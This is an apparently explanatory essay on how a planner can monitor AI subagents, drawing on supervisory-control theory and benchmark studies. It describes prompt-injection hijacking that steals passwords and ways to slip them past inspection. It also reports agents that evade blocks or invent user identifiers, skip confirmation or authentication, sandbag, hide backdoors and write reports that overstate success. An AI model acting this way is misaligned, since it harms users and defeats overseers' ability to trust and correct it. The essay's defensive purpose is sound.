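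An attacker can get passwords past a content inspection by encoding them or hiding them in an innocent-looking summary. Blocking every request after the subagent reads the file stops disguised passwords too, but it misses passwords the subagent got from a source the log doesn't cover. It also blocks an honest subagent that had a good reason to open the file. Restricting the destination is cruder than either remedy but harder to get around, unless the attacker can also read what arrives at the user's address.

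### Why there may be no best rule

If a rule is not controllable, a designer can always replace it with the largest controllable rule inside it, which is the unique best substitute. This works because the union of two controllable rules is controllable. The same is not always true of observable rules, as a variation on the example shows.

Suppose the supervisor can now block k as well, by changing the permissions on the credentials file, but still gets no record of whether the subagent used a permission to read it. Suppose also that some assignments need the credentials to log in to the page. The user accepts a read or a post, but not a read followed by a post. The supervisor can enforce either of these rules:

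- no reads, with posts allowed (r w d and r x w d)
- reads allowed, with no posts (r w d and r k w d)

Both rules are observable, and neither contains the other. Allowing everything that either rule allows brings back the original problem, because after r the supervisor does not know whether the subagent has read the file. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, call the observability test "myopic" because it compares only the runs within one rule and ignores those the other permits. Which rule is better depends on whether the user needs logins more than posts, so no calculation can settle it.

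Control theorists often avoid the choice by requiring a stronger property, *normality*. A rule is normal if every possible run that looks like an allowed run is itself allowed, or in symbols A = P⁻¹(P(A)) ∩ L, where P⁻¹ recovers all the runs that fit an observation. The union of normal rules is normal, so a largest one always exists. Schmidt, in *Advanced Topics in Supervisory Control for Discrete Event Systems*, gives a formula for it:

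A \ (P⁻¹(P(L \ A)) Σ*)

The formula removes from A every run that looks like a forbidden run, meaning one in L \ A, along with all continuations of those runs (Σ* stands for any sequence of events). In the login example, r k x is forbidden and looks like r x, so the formula removes r x and leaves the rule that allows reads but no posts.

The result can be much stricter than necessary. Suppose the user doesn't need logins and wants to allow only r w d and r x w d. The supervisor can enforce this perfectly by blocking all reads of the credentials file. But r k is forbidden and looks like r to the supervisor, so the formula removes r and everything after it, and the subagent is not allowed even to open the web page. This happens because a normal rule never relies on blocking an event the supervisor cannot see.

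Cai and colleagues propose a compromise, *relative observability*, which compares runs against a fixed reference set. It still guarantees that a largest rule exists, and it lets the supervisor block hidden events. If the reference set is the user's own rule, it keeps both r w d and r x w d in this example.

Komenda and Masopust (2019), in *Conditions for Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, note that observability and normality coincide when every controllable event is observable. In that case, a single best rule exists. This is a good practical reason for any software that can block an action to also record it.

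Recording the right moment matters as much as recording more. Su's *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* describes a warehouse where two cars follow the same four sections of track and must never share any of the first three. The supervisor can stop a car from entering any section except the second. If it could observe every move, it could release the second car once the first reached the third section. In Su's first layout, sensors report only when a car enters the first or last section, so the second car has to wait until the first enters the last.

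Su then moves the later sensor to report entry to the third section instead. The number of sensors is the same, but the largest normal rule is now empty, so no car may move. The supervisor can no longer detect when the first car has left the third section, so it can never safely let the second car in.

Overblocking also affects real agents, though missing information is only one of its causes. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an offline replay of agent runs in which generic rules fired on 29.3% of the benign ones.

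### Detecting, preventing and predicting

To predict a fault, the planner has to know that one is bound to happen, whereas detection requires knowing that one already has. Yin defines a fault as *predictable* if, by the time a run reaches a point where the fault could come next, the observer is already certain that it will occur within a bounded number of steps. Zhao and colleagues describe this as forecasting faults with no false alarms and no misses.

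Subagents are usually not that predictable. After r, a subagent might read the credentials or write the summary, so k can't be predicted even if every event is visible. To prevent harm, the supervisor only needs to know that a request at this point would break the rule, not whether the subagent will send the passwords.

A supervisor can prevent a theft without detecting the attempt. If file permissions block every read of the credentials and nobody records the failed attempts, the credentials are safe, but the planner gets no sign that the subagent was hijacked and may still rely on its summary.

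The reverse happens when the planner gets a complete log too late. Suppose the software sends the planner every event in r k x w d, but only after d. Because the log includes k, the planner can be certain of the hijacking three events after the read, so the system is diagnosable. But the planner sees nothing while the subagent is working, so the runs r and r k both produce an empty observation, and the attacker already has the passwords by the time the log arrives.

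| What the planner or monitor receives | Does it reveal the hijacking? | Can it stop the theft and still allow permitted posts? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| "Done", at the end | No | No |
| Each request without its contents, as it goes out | No | No |
| The credential read, as soon as it happens | Yes | Yes |
| The destination and contents of each request, before it goes out | Yes, if the subagent tries to post the passwords | Yes |
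| The complete log, at the end | Yes | No |

How much the delay matters depends on whether someone can undo the action. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes SagaLLM, a system that assigns compensation agents to the actions in a workflow so that later steps can make up for earlier ones. If a subagent overwrites a file that has a backup, a log at the end may be enough. Changing stolen passwords stops further use of them but doesn't undo what the attacker has already done.

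### How often a supervisor must look

The theorem assumes, as Lima states explicitly, that the supervisor updates its decision after a visible event before any hidden event can follow. Ramadge and Wonham warn that even for controllable rules, the guarantee of a single best solution can fail once a model includes communication delay.

A supervisor must be up to date whenever the subagent attempts a controllable event whose permission depends on the past, but it does not have to study every step as it happens. In the example, the software must hold x until the supervisor has processed every earlier record. If the subagent carries on without waiting, a monitor that receives the same records in a stream may not have caught up when the subagent attempts x.

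Checking at fixed intervals is weaker still. Suppose the subagent sends the credentials 3.75 seconds after reading them, and a monitor checks the log once a minute. If the timing is random, a check falls within that gap in 3.75/60, or about 6%, of cases. Checking every ten seconds raises this to 37.5%. Pausing the subagent before it sends a request lets the monitor catch every case in which the log shows the read, and adds no delay if the subagent never sends a request.

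### What a pause costs

The delay depends mostly on what does the checking. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) timed several rule-based checks over 10,000 calls each, using a mock language model. The slowest in ordinary use, which searches text for sensitive patterns, averaged about 0.24 milliseconds.

Checking with another language model takes hundreds or thousands of times longer. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) measured 277 steps of an agent built on GPT-5.5, which took 3.75 seconds per step. The paper's own monitor added 1.57 seconds, or 42%, to each step. It returned a decision with a reason, and a question when it referred the decision to a person. Llama Guard 3 8B, a smaller safety model, took 0.15 seconds but returned only "safe" or "unsafe".

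Pausing only before risky calls removes most of this delay. At those speeds, a run of 100 steps takes 375 seconds, and checking every step adds 157 seconds. If only five of the steps send data out, checking just those adds about 8 seconds, or 2%. The saving depends on identifying risky calls in advance, and for a general tool such as a shell, that may require inspecting every command.

Refusing an action can cause problems beyond delay. In the classical theory, a forbidden event does not occur. A language-model agent instead gets the refusal as an error message and, as *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* points out, may propose the action again. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) tested checks of this kind on simulated customer-service tasks. The checks intercepted rule-breaking actions in up to 94% of episodes, but the agents often ran out of turns before finding an acceptable alternative.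 *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes agents that responded to a block by finding another unsafe route, or by inventing user identifiers to get past authentication. The planner should therefore see refused attempts as well as completed actions, because a subagent's final summary may not mention that it kept trying to send data after a refusal.

Blocking actions can also help the agent finish its work. On a benchmark in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), checks before execution raised task success by stopping actions that would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to complete.

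These effects appear only when the check runs live. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* notes that one proposed interception method, AASL, has been tested only on recorded failures. Replaying a failure can show that the check would have refused the harmful call, but not what the agent would have tried next.

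## When is the result alone enough?

Holding requests, inspecting commands and reading logs all cost something, and some assignments need none of it. A planner can accept a subagent's work on the strength of the result alone if three conditions hold:

- The planner can check the result against everything the assignment asked for.
- Side effects stay inside a closed environment, or the planner can see them by another route.
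- No rule governs how the subagent does the work.

Under these conditions, any two runs with the same result deserve the same verdict. Let R(s) be the result of a finished run s. Then for all finished runs s and s′ with R(s) = R(s′):

s is acceptable if and only if s′ is acceptable

The web-page example fails this test because the permitted run r x w d and the hijacked run r k x w d can have the same result. It also fails the first condition, that the planner must be able to tell good results from bad ones, because a planner that hasn't read the page can't tell whether the summary is accurate.

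### A machine-checked proof

Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker then verifies every step. Suppose a planner writes a theorem in this form and asks a subagent for a proof. The subagent works in a sealed environment that has a mathematics library but no network connection or credentials. Only the proof leaves the environment, and the software then deletes everything else.

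This assignment meets all three conditions. The checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results, the environment confines the side effects, and the user doesn't care how the subagent found the proof, since failed attempts along the way don't make it less valid. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, gives mathematical proofs as an example of work that allows "trustless" delegation.

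The planner has to set the theorem and the permitted axioms, or the subagent could prove something easier. The checker has to run where the subagent can't alter it. The planner should rely on the checker's verdict and not on comments in the file, which could contain instructions aimed at the planner. Tomašev and colleagues list this kind of attack on AI critics among the threats to delegation.

The third condition is slightly stricter than necessary. Suppose the user also forbids the subagent from looking up a published proof online. The planner couldn't detect a breach from the finished proof, but a subagent without a network connection can't commit one. The planner doesn't need to observe compliance with a rule that the environment enforces.

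### A correct update without the required confirmation

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, describe a case that fails the third condition, from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers. A customer agreed to a cheaper flight the next day and asked for the refund on a travel certificate, but the booking system rejected the certificate. The agent, running on the model Kimi-K2-Thinking, then used the customer's gift card without asking again, although the policy required explicit confirmation. The benchmark gave full marks because the booking, including the use of the gift card, matched the expected one.

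*PROBE* (2026), a paper on auditing agents for policy compliance, points out that inspecting the database can't reveal whether an agent booked a flight before the customer confirmed the itinerary and price. An agent that had asked first and heard "yes" would have left the same booking, because the two runs differ only in what happened before the update.

Benchmarks compare the database with a known answer, but a planner may see only a message that the job is finished. *Reason Less, Verify More* found that 78% of the observed failures on a set of airline tasks left the database wrong without any tool raising an error. The tools accepted every well-formed request, even those the policy forbade. The planner therefore needs to see the database itself or a record of the changes to meet the second condition.

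Whether a rule forbids a step or requires one affects when the planner can judge it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) turns rules into small automata that read an agent's tool calls. Such a checker can block a refund as soon as the agent attempts it without approval. But if a notice must follow every complaint, the agent can still comply until the session ends, so only a record that runs to the end can prove that the agent never sent the notice.

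Many assignments fall between the proof and the flight change:

| Assignment | Why the result is not enough | What would help |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Summarise a web page, with network access | The subagent may also have sent data out | A closed network or a log of requests with their contents |
| Write a program that passes a set of tests | The tests cover only some inputs | A formal proof of the program's behaviour or a separate review |
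| Change a booking after the customer agrees | The booking doesn't show whether the customer agreed | A record of the confirmation, or software that waits for it |
| Research an open question | No test covers everything the user asked for | Sources that the planner can open, or a second investigation |

Programs are the easiest results to misjudge, because a passing test looks much like a proof. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs. If a subagent hides a fault that only one input triggers, a million random tests have about a 5 in 10^14 chance of finding it. Tomašev and colleagues warn about subagents that complete a task but hide a *backdoor*, a weakness that someone can exploit later.

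### Holmstrom's test for a useful signal

Economists study a related problem called moral hazard, in which an employer sees a worker's output but not the worker's effort, and luck also affects the output. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) asked when both sides would gain from basing pay on a further signal, such as a supervisor's observations.

Let a be the worker's conduct, x the outcome and y the signal, and let f(x, y; a) be the probability of seeing x and y together given a. The signal has no value exactly when f splits into two factors:

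f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

Conduct appears only in h, which doesn't contain the signal, so y adds no information about a once the employer knows x. Statisticians call x a *sufficient statistic* in this case. If f doesn't split this way, some contract that uses y leaves both sides better off.

Holmstrom's example is a repairer who looks after one part of a machine, while another part fails for reasons outside the repairer's control. Suppose both parts have exponentially distributed lifetimes, averaging a years for the repairer's part and 10 years for the other, and that better care raises a. When the machine breaks down, the chance that the repairer's part caused it is 10/(a + 10), however long the machine ran. That chance is 83% if a = 2 and 67% if a = 5. The cause of the breakdown is therefore evidence about the repairer's care, even for an employer who already knows how long the machine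 ran.

For a planner, x is the result and y is the log. In the flight change, the log is informative because it shows whether the agent asked, which the booking doesn't. A log of the proof search would also be informative about the agent's conduct, since it would show the dead ends. But the planner only has to judge whether the work is acceptable, and the checked proof is enough for that.

Holmstrom concludes that any informative signal, however noisy, has some value if it is free. But the theorem doesn't quantify that value, and real signals cost money. An employer can save money by investigating only after a bad outcome, though that would have missed the flight change, whose outcome was good. The employer can also check at random. If a check reveals conduct exactly and the employer can impose large penalties, even very rare checks can keep the worker honest. For a worker who cares only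 about average pay, a shortcut worth $1 isn't worthwhile if the employer checks one job in 100 and the fine is more than $100.

This deterrent may not work on a language model. Holmstrom's worker dislikes effort and risk, knows how pay depends on the evidence, and acts accordingly. A deployed model earns no wage, and a penalty after one run doesn't affect the next unless someone retrains the model, changes its instructions or replaces it. The problem may also be something other than shirking. An overeager subagent does more than it was asked to do, and a hijacked one follows someone else's instructions. Tomašev and colleagues say most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but also cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on evaluations.

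The theory may fit training better than deployment, because rewards in training play a role similar to pay. A reward that depends only on the final database gives the model no reason to ask for confirmation. In deployment, without deterrence, checking a random 1% of runs finds only about 1% of the violations.

Holmstrom's proof of the informativeness principle assumes that one can find the worker's best choice by considering small changes in effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that the principle can fail where this shortcut is invalid, but only when the problem's parameters coincide exactly. The definition of an informative signal doesn't depend on incentives. For a planner that can't deter anyone, a log is worth reading if it might change the decision to accept the result.

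### How often correct results hide violations

Cao, Driouich and Thomas measured what they call *corrupt success*, meaning a run that reaches the right final state but breaks at least one of six requirements. The agent must:

- follow the policy in its actions
- describe the policy accurately
- report data accurately
- do what it claims to have done
- respect the customer's stated wishes
- answer the customer's questions

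Three models each attempted every τ-bench task four times. GPT-5 then judged the full transcripts, with access to the policy and the expected answer.

| Model | Tasks | Successful runs | Successful runs with no violation | Share of successes with a violation |
| :- | :- | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
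| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The researchers then read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed 94% to 95% of the flags for each model. The judge therefore raised few false alarms, but this check didn't measure how many violations it missed.

Many of the violations concern what the agent told the customer, such as a wrong price or an invented rule. Only 13 of GPT-5's 32 flagged airline cases involved an action, decision or offer that broke policy. That is about 11% of its airline successes, compared with 28% for Mistral. These figures are more relevant to a planner that must guard against unauthorised actions, though a wrong statement can also cost a customer money.

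*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) used a broader definition. Its tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions, then uses GPT-5 mini to check the recorded run against them. It also predicts which steps the agent should take and marks any departures. The researchers applied it to 424 runs of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, got a perfect score in 58 of its runs, and AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of those (83%).

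The share of runs that contain a violation depends strongly on the number of rules. For one airline run, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about output and 36 about the order of steps. If an agent broke each of those 104 rules in 1% of runs, independently of the others, 65% of its runs would contain at least one violation.

### Are the violations harmless?

Some of these violations are clearly minor. The airline instructions told the agent not to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message, and Claude did so in 128 of its 140 runs. Only 12 runs lacked this violation, so at least 46 of the 58 perfect runs must have contained it. This one rule could therefore account for nearly all of the 48 perfect runs that broke a rule, which makes the 83% a poor measure of how often Claude broke a rule that matters. Claude also skipped the required calculator 11 times, including once when it correctly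 added $248 and $259 to get $507. Sharma and colleagues concede that such a shortcut can look more like a strength than a fault.

But the same tool found seven cases in which another model, o4-mini, skipped required authentication. The final database is still correct if the request came from the real customer. An agent that routinely skips authentication will also serve impostors, and a score based on honest customers won't reflect this.

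Another problem with the objection is that a planner, unlike a benchmark, has no answer key showing that the gift card was the right choice. It has to rely on the customer's confirmation to learn what the customer wants. If 5% of customers would refuse the substitute payment, an agent that never asks them gets 5% of these bookings wrong, and the database doesn't show which ones.

Other rules matter even if nobody doubts the outcome. A bank may owe a customer information about a dispute whether or not the customer would have acted on it. Designers should therefore separate mandatory rules from advice, as Sharma and colleagues recommend. If a rule exists only to produce a good result and the planner can verify that result fully, the designer can drop the rule so that the planner doesn't have to monitor it.

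### Results from October 2026

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including banking and healthcare. It drew 53 rules from published regulations and linked each to evidence in the transcript. Programs checked requirements such as the order of events, and a language model judged those that depend on wording.

Of 840 runs, 582 (69%) achieved the right outcome, but only 116 (14%) also followed every applicable rule. So 80% of the successful runs broke at least one rule, and every model had such runs. In one example, two agents file identical disputes with a bank, but only one tells the customer that the bank needs written confirmation and where to send it.

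The problem clearly hasn't disappeared with newer models, but the 80% doesn't mean that they behave worse than GPT-5 did, because the tasks and rules are different. The grading is also strict, since one failed requirement makes the whole run fail, however minor it is. Yu and colleagues caution that a failure isn't a legal finding.

In the benchmark's default mode, the agent prepared a draft but couldn't submit it. The software submitted it only after the customer had confirmed the required fields. This prevents the error in the flight change. In most successes, the agent still broke some other rule that the software didn't enforce, such as one about disclosures or promises.

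### Splitting tasks until each part is checkable

Tomašev and colleagues propose *contract-first decomposition*, in which a planner delegates a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the planner keeps splitting the task until each part can be verified with an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof.

Splitting a task can even make compliance with a rule about conduct checkable from the result. In the flight change, one subagent could obtain the customer's agreement through a form that records the flights, price and payment method. A second step could then have permission to make only that change. If the first subagent never obtained the agreement, the completed form would be missing, and the planner could notice that without reading the conversation.

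Checking each subtask separately can miss problems in the combined result. Suppose a policy limits refunds to $500 per customer, and five subagents each issue the same customer $200. Each refund passes its own check, but the customer receives $1,000. To catch this, the planner needs a record of the total. Some work is also hard to split into subtasks. Tomašev and colleagues give open-ended research as an example and say that it needs either highly trusted agents or expensive oversight.

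For such work, they distinguish two kinds of monitoring. *Outcome-level monitoring* judges the final result, for example with a pass or fail, a score or written feedback. *Process-level monitoring* follows intermediate states, resource use and methods during the work. They consider process-level monitoring essential for tasks that are long or critical, or where the method matters as much as the result. The flight change shows that even a short, routine task can need it. The framework is a design proposal with no experiments, so it doesn't show how often planners could split real assignments this way or what resources that would require.

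### Governing by success rates

*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) treats review as a scarce resource and doesn't require a check on every result. The planner measures how often an agent succeeds at each kind of task and uses those rates to decide how much work to delegate and where to review it.

Azevedo separates the agent's raw success rate p from the rate after a reviewer has corrected some errors. If the reviewer catches a share c of the errors, the delivered rate is

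q = p + (1 − p)c

With p = 0.667 and c = 0.7, q is 0.90. Someone who sees only the delivered work would believe the agent is right nine times in ten, when it gets a third of its tasks wrong. Azevedo calls this *masking* and argues that an agent's authority should depend on p. The advice applies directly to planners, because a planner that silently repairs its subagents' work and records only the final quality loses the evidence it needs to assign the next task.

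The theory then allocates work in proportion to p√(p(1 − p)), up to a cap that rises with p. This expression is largest at p = 0.75. It is lower for a nearly perfect agent, in whose work reviewers seldom find errors, and for a very weak agent, whose work mostly needs redoing. The theory also gives the minimum share of results that someone must review. For 80% quality from an agent with p = 0.55 and a reviewer who catches 65% of errors, that share is 0.25/(0.45 × 0.65), or about 85%.

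This approach makes sense for high-volume work where each result is simply right or wrong. But how it divides the work depends on what counts as a success. On the τ-bench retail tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of runs and Mistral in 68%, so before any cap, Azevedo's formula gives them almost equal amounts of work. If only runs without a violation count, the rates are 58% and 16%, and GPT-5 gets nearly five times as much. A planner can use the stricter rates only if somebody has examined the process in enough runs to estimate them.

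An agent can also earn a high rate by accepting only easy tasks, as Tomašev and colleagues note about reputation scores. Tests may also never trigger the rules in question. In *PROBE*, a set of scripted tests reached 5% coverage on its own and 55% when the testers supplied the triggers for each policy.

Azevedo acknowledges that the validation is synthetic and that the simulated agents don't adapt strategically to the reviewer. This matters most for hijacking, where a subagent may finish its assignment correctly after stealing passwords. A rate based on results counts every such run as a success.

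An agent with a perfect record of conduct may still misbehave occasionally. One that misbehaves in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of producing 300 clean runs in a row.

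## How far can a subagent's own report be trusted?

When a planner can't judge a job by its result, the subagent's report is the easiest further evidence to get, because the subagent sends one anyway. A hijacked subagent may lie in its report, and even one that hasn't been attacked can describe its work wrongly.

A report's accuracy is separate from the task's success. A subagent can fail and say so, or do the job well and miscount the files it changed. It can also break a rule while reaching a correct result and disclose the violation.

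A subagent can also make a claim that its evidence doesn't support, even if the claim is true. Suppose the subagent in the web-page example reports that it posted the summary to the user's address. If it never sent a request, the claim is false. If it sent the request but didn't read the server's reply, the summary may have arrived, but the subagent doesn't have enough evidence to say so. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) call both kinds of claim *unfaithful* in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, but they note that missing evidence doesn't prove a claim false.

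A subagent can give a correct verdict and still write a faulty report. In a small controlled test described in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) gave two models records of 16 software checks in several versions, some with parts missing, and asked for a verdict and a report. Of 128 outputs, 122 contained a usable verdict, and all of these verdicts were correct. But a planner that checked only the verdicts would have missed 16 responses that misstated facts from the record and 11 others that claimed more than the evidence allowed.

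### Reports from real coding sessions

SWE-chat is a collection of conversations between software developers and coding agents, from public repositories whose owners agreed to have their sessions logged. Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one complete work report from each of the 467 that had a suitable one. They excluded 16 reports as out of scope and another 16 whose scope they could not settle, which left 435.

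One author compared each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted something specific that the records didn't establish. The lack of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim; 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

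With a random sample of this size, the margin of error is about plus or minus 4.5 percentage points. The choice of data probably matters more, because developers who publish their logs are early adopters and abandoned sessions may leave no log. Claims the annotators couldn't settle did not count as unfaithful, so the true share may be higher. The agents were writing for developers, and a subagent might write differently for a planner.

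Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions, including some from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported the status of its own work. That is a share of complaints, so it isn't comparable with the 37.24%. This share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of such episodes fell, so false reports didn't necessarily become more common.

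Newer models may do better. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic reported in July 2026 that in a surprising number of cases Opus 5 had confidently stated answers it was unsure of. I would therefore not apply the 37.24% figure to a current model without measuring it again.

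### What the reports get wrong

Yang and colleagues classified the errors using a separate set of cases. They started from 1,221 passages that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, and kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. This gave 395 claims, and they could classify 339 of them.

| Kind of error | Claims | Share of 339 | Example |
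| :- | -: | -: | :- |
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent raised a default limit from 100 to 20,000 results and told the user to search again, but the interface still requested 100 |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items after adding four to the existing six |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for silent playback without isolating it as the cause |
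| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent edited a settings list and credited the change to a different part of the interface |

Some claims belong to more than one category. The 69.3% describes errors that users noticed and agents conceded, not the errors in the 162 reports. Users who run a broken program soon find out that it doesn't work, but they may never notice a wrong explanation of why it failed, so overstated success may be overrepresented.

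In 110 of the claims in that category, the agent said that work was complete or correct when a required part was not. In 71 others, it promised behaviour that failed under a condition the task included. In 56, it took an intermediate step, such as an edit or a limited test, as proof that the whole thing worked.

### A push to the wrong branch and an outdated health check

One developer's task for an agent involved a *pull request*, a proposal to merge one branch of a project's code into another. The pull request's branch was in a contributor's *fork*, a separate copy of the project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had created a new branch in the main repository, so the pull request hadn't changed.

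The developer noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried the expected branch name, again without effect. It then found that it had been pushing to the wrong repository, so it connected to the fork, pushed the merged version there and confirmed that the pull request now pointed to it.

In another session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The deployment system had returned a healthy result, but for an older version of the code. Later checks found that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started.

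The tests, the push and the healthy result were all real. An action log that recorded only "225 tests passed", "push succeeded" and "service healthy" would have supported both reports. Event x in the web-page example has the same weakness, because it stands for two different requests. The log would have exposed the errors only if it also showed where the push went and which commit the healthy service was running.

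### When the reader believes the report

A developer caught the missing push, but a planner may pass an error on. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on summarising documents with a subagent's help. The subagent returned five sentences about each document, without the source text, and the researchers had replaced one main claim with a false one. On average, the models repeated the false claim in 40.1% of cases. When models used a subagent's reading report to answer questions about long documents, the figure was 94.7%. Because the researchers planted these errors, the test measures how readily planners accept a wrong report, not how often subagents write one. Telling the models to verify what the tool returned reduced the problem.

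Correcting a wrong report takes work even after a user challenges it. Across 286 cases of challenged claims from SWE-chat, the recorded response and execution time averaged 12.71 minutes, with a median of 5.57, and one case in ten took more than about 32 minutes. Users needed 4.3 further turns on average, and they expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages, compared with 17.90% in a random sample from other sessions. The recorded time excludes pauses in which the agent waited for the user, so it leaves out much of the human effort. But some of these exchanges also finished or repaired the work, so the wrong report doesn't account for all of the time and turns.

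### Comparing each claim with the record

FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on the model GPT-6 Astra, splits a report into checkable claims. It compares each claim with the preceding conversation and tool records, using the four kinds of error as a guide, and returns a judgement with supporting evidence. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same reports and records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

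They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. *Precision* (P) is the share of alarms that are right, and *recall* (R) is the share of unfaithful claims that receive an alarm. The *F1 score*, 2PR/(P + R), is high only if both are high. *Macro-F1* averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims, so the more numerous faithful claims can't dominate the result.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Plain request |
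| :- | -: | -: |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| F1 on unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 on faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

These rates imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector found 421 of them with 42 false alarms, while the plain request found 289 with 78 false alarms.

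Judging by the same figures, errors seem to cluster in certain reports. About one claim in five was unfaithful, and a report contained 5.8 scored claims on average. If errors were spread at random, about 73% of reports would contain at least one, roughly twice the share the annotators found. A planner that catches one unfaithful claim therefore has good reason to check the others in the same report.

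Both methods had the full record, so the comparison measures the value of a more careful procedure, not how well a model can detect errors from the report alone. Some errors can't be detected from the report alone, because an agent that had deployed its fix could also have written "deployed and healthy".

A report's wording can still give statistical clues about whether it is true. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) trained a simple classifier on words and word pairs in agents' closing messages to customers. The classifier separated real successes from *false successes*, in which the agent claims completion but the database shows otherwise. On tasks it hadn't seen, it scored an AUC of 0.85. AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and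 tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, the score fell to 0.70. The classifier depends on habits of phrasing, which differ between domains and which a new model may not share.

### Admissions of failure are more reliable

In Advani's data, 1,730 of 9,876 customer-service runs (17.5%) failed, and the agent claimed success in 616 of those failures. If the agent also claimed success in every successful run, about 7% of the runs with such a claim had failed. Under that assumption, a planner that sees a claim of success can more than halve its estimate of the chance of failure, but it can't rule failure out.

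Agents rarely report a failure that didn't happen. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, found nine final reports that the record didn't support, and all nine claimed completion. In 21 other reports, the agent admitted failure or only partial completion, and the record contradicted none of them. The sample is small, but a planner can reasonably accept an admission of failure and save its checking for claims of success.

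Agents may also make fewer false claims when someone else can check them. In Advani's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could see the state of the system, agents falsely claimed success in 3% of failures, compared with 45% in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks. But telecom was the only domain where the customer could see this, and its tasks also differed in other ways.

### Which object, which version, which conditions?

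Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of the 395 challenged claims (14%). In each case the user had objected and the agent had conceded, but the records did not establish the state of the work that the claim described. The researchers don't list what was missing each time, but they accepted a later check as evidence only if it concerned the same target, under the same conditions and in the same state, after allowing for any changes in between. A log needs to record these details when the work happens, because a reader may not be able to reconstruct them afterwards.

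| Claim | Object | Version | Conditions |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| "The pull request has the changes" | The repository and branch that received the push, and the branch that the pull request tracks | The commit at the top of that branch | Whether the pull request was still open |
| "Production is healthy" | The live service | The commit it is running | When the health check ran |
| "The plugin starts normally" | The plugin | The build that the agent tested | Whether the test used the real services |

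The third claim is based on another SWE-chat case. An agent rebuilt a plugin, started it with a mock client in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent report the successful mock test and add that it has not checked startup with the real program. This wording avoids the false claim and keeps the useful result, which would be lost if the subagent reported almost nothing.

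Even when an agent has run tests, it may not have tested the version it delivers. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

Gao describes a test that passed on the right file and version but didn't establish the claim. The task was to fix a `flush` command in Django, a web framework, so that it sent waiting output immediately. The test wrote some text, called `flush`, wrote more text, and checked whether the output had been flushed at any point. An agent built on a Qwen model passed the test by making every write flush automatically, but left the command itself broken. When Gao cleared the record of flushes just before calling `flush`, the repair failed. Gao's scheme for describing evidence therefore includes the operation being checked and the recorded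 event counted as proof, along with the source version, the check and the phase of the run.

The surrounding software can record much of this, such as the commit and destination of each push, without asking the subagent. The report can then point to the record. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), each claim comes with a locator that a verifier uses to fetch the original source. The verifier compares exact values mechanically and passes claims that need interpretation to a separate model, which receives only the claim and the cited passage. The verifier rejected a claim that an agent had emailed a report because the cited source couldn't be retrieved.

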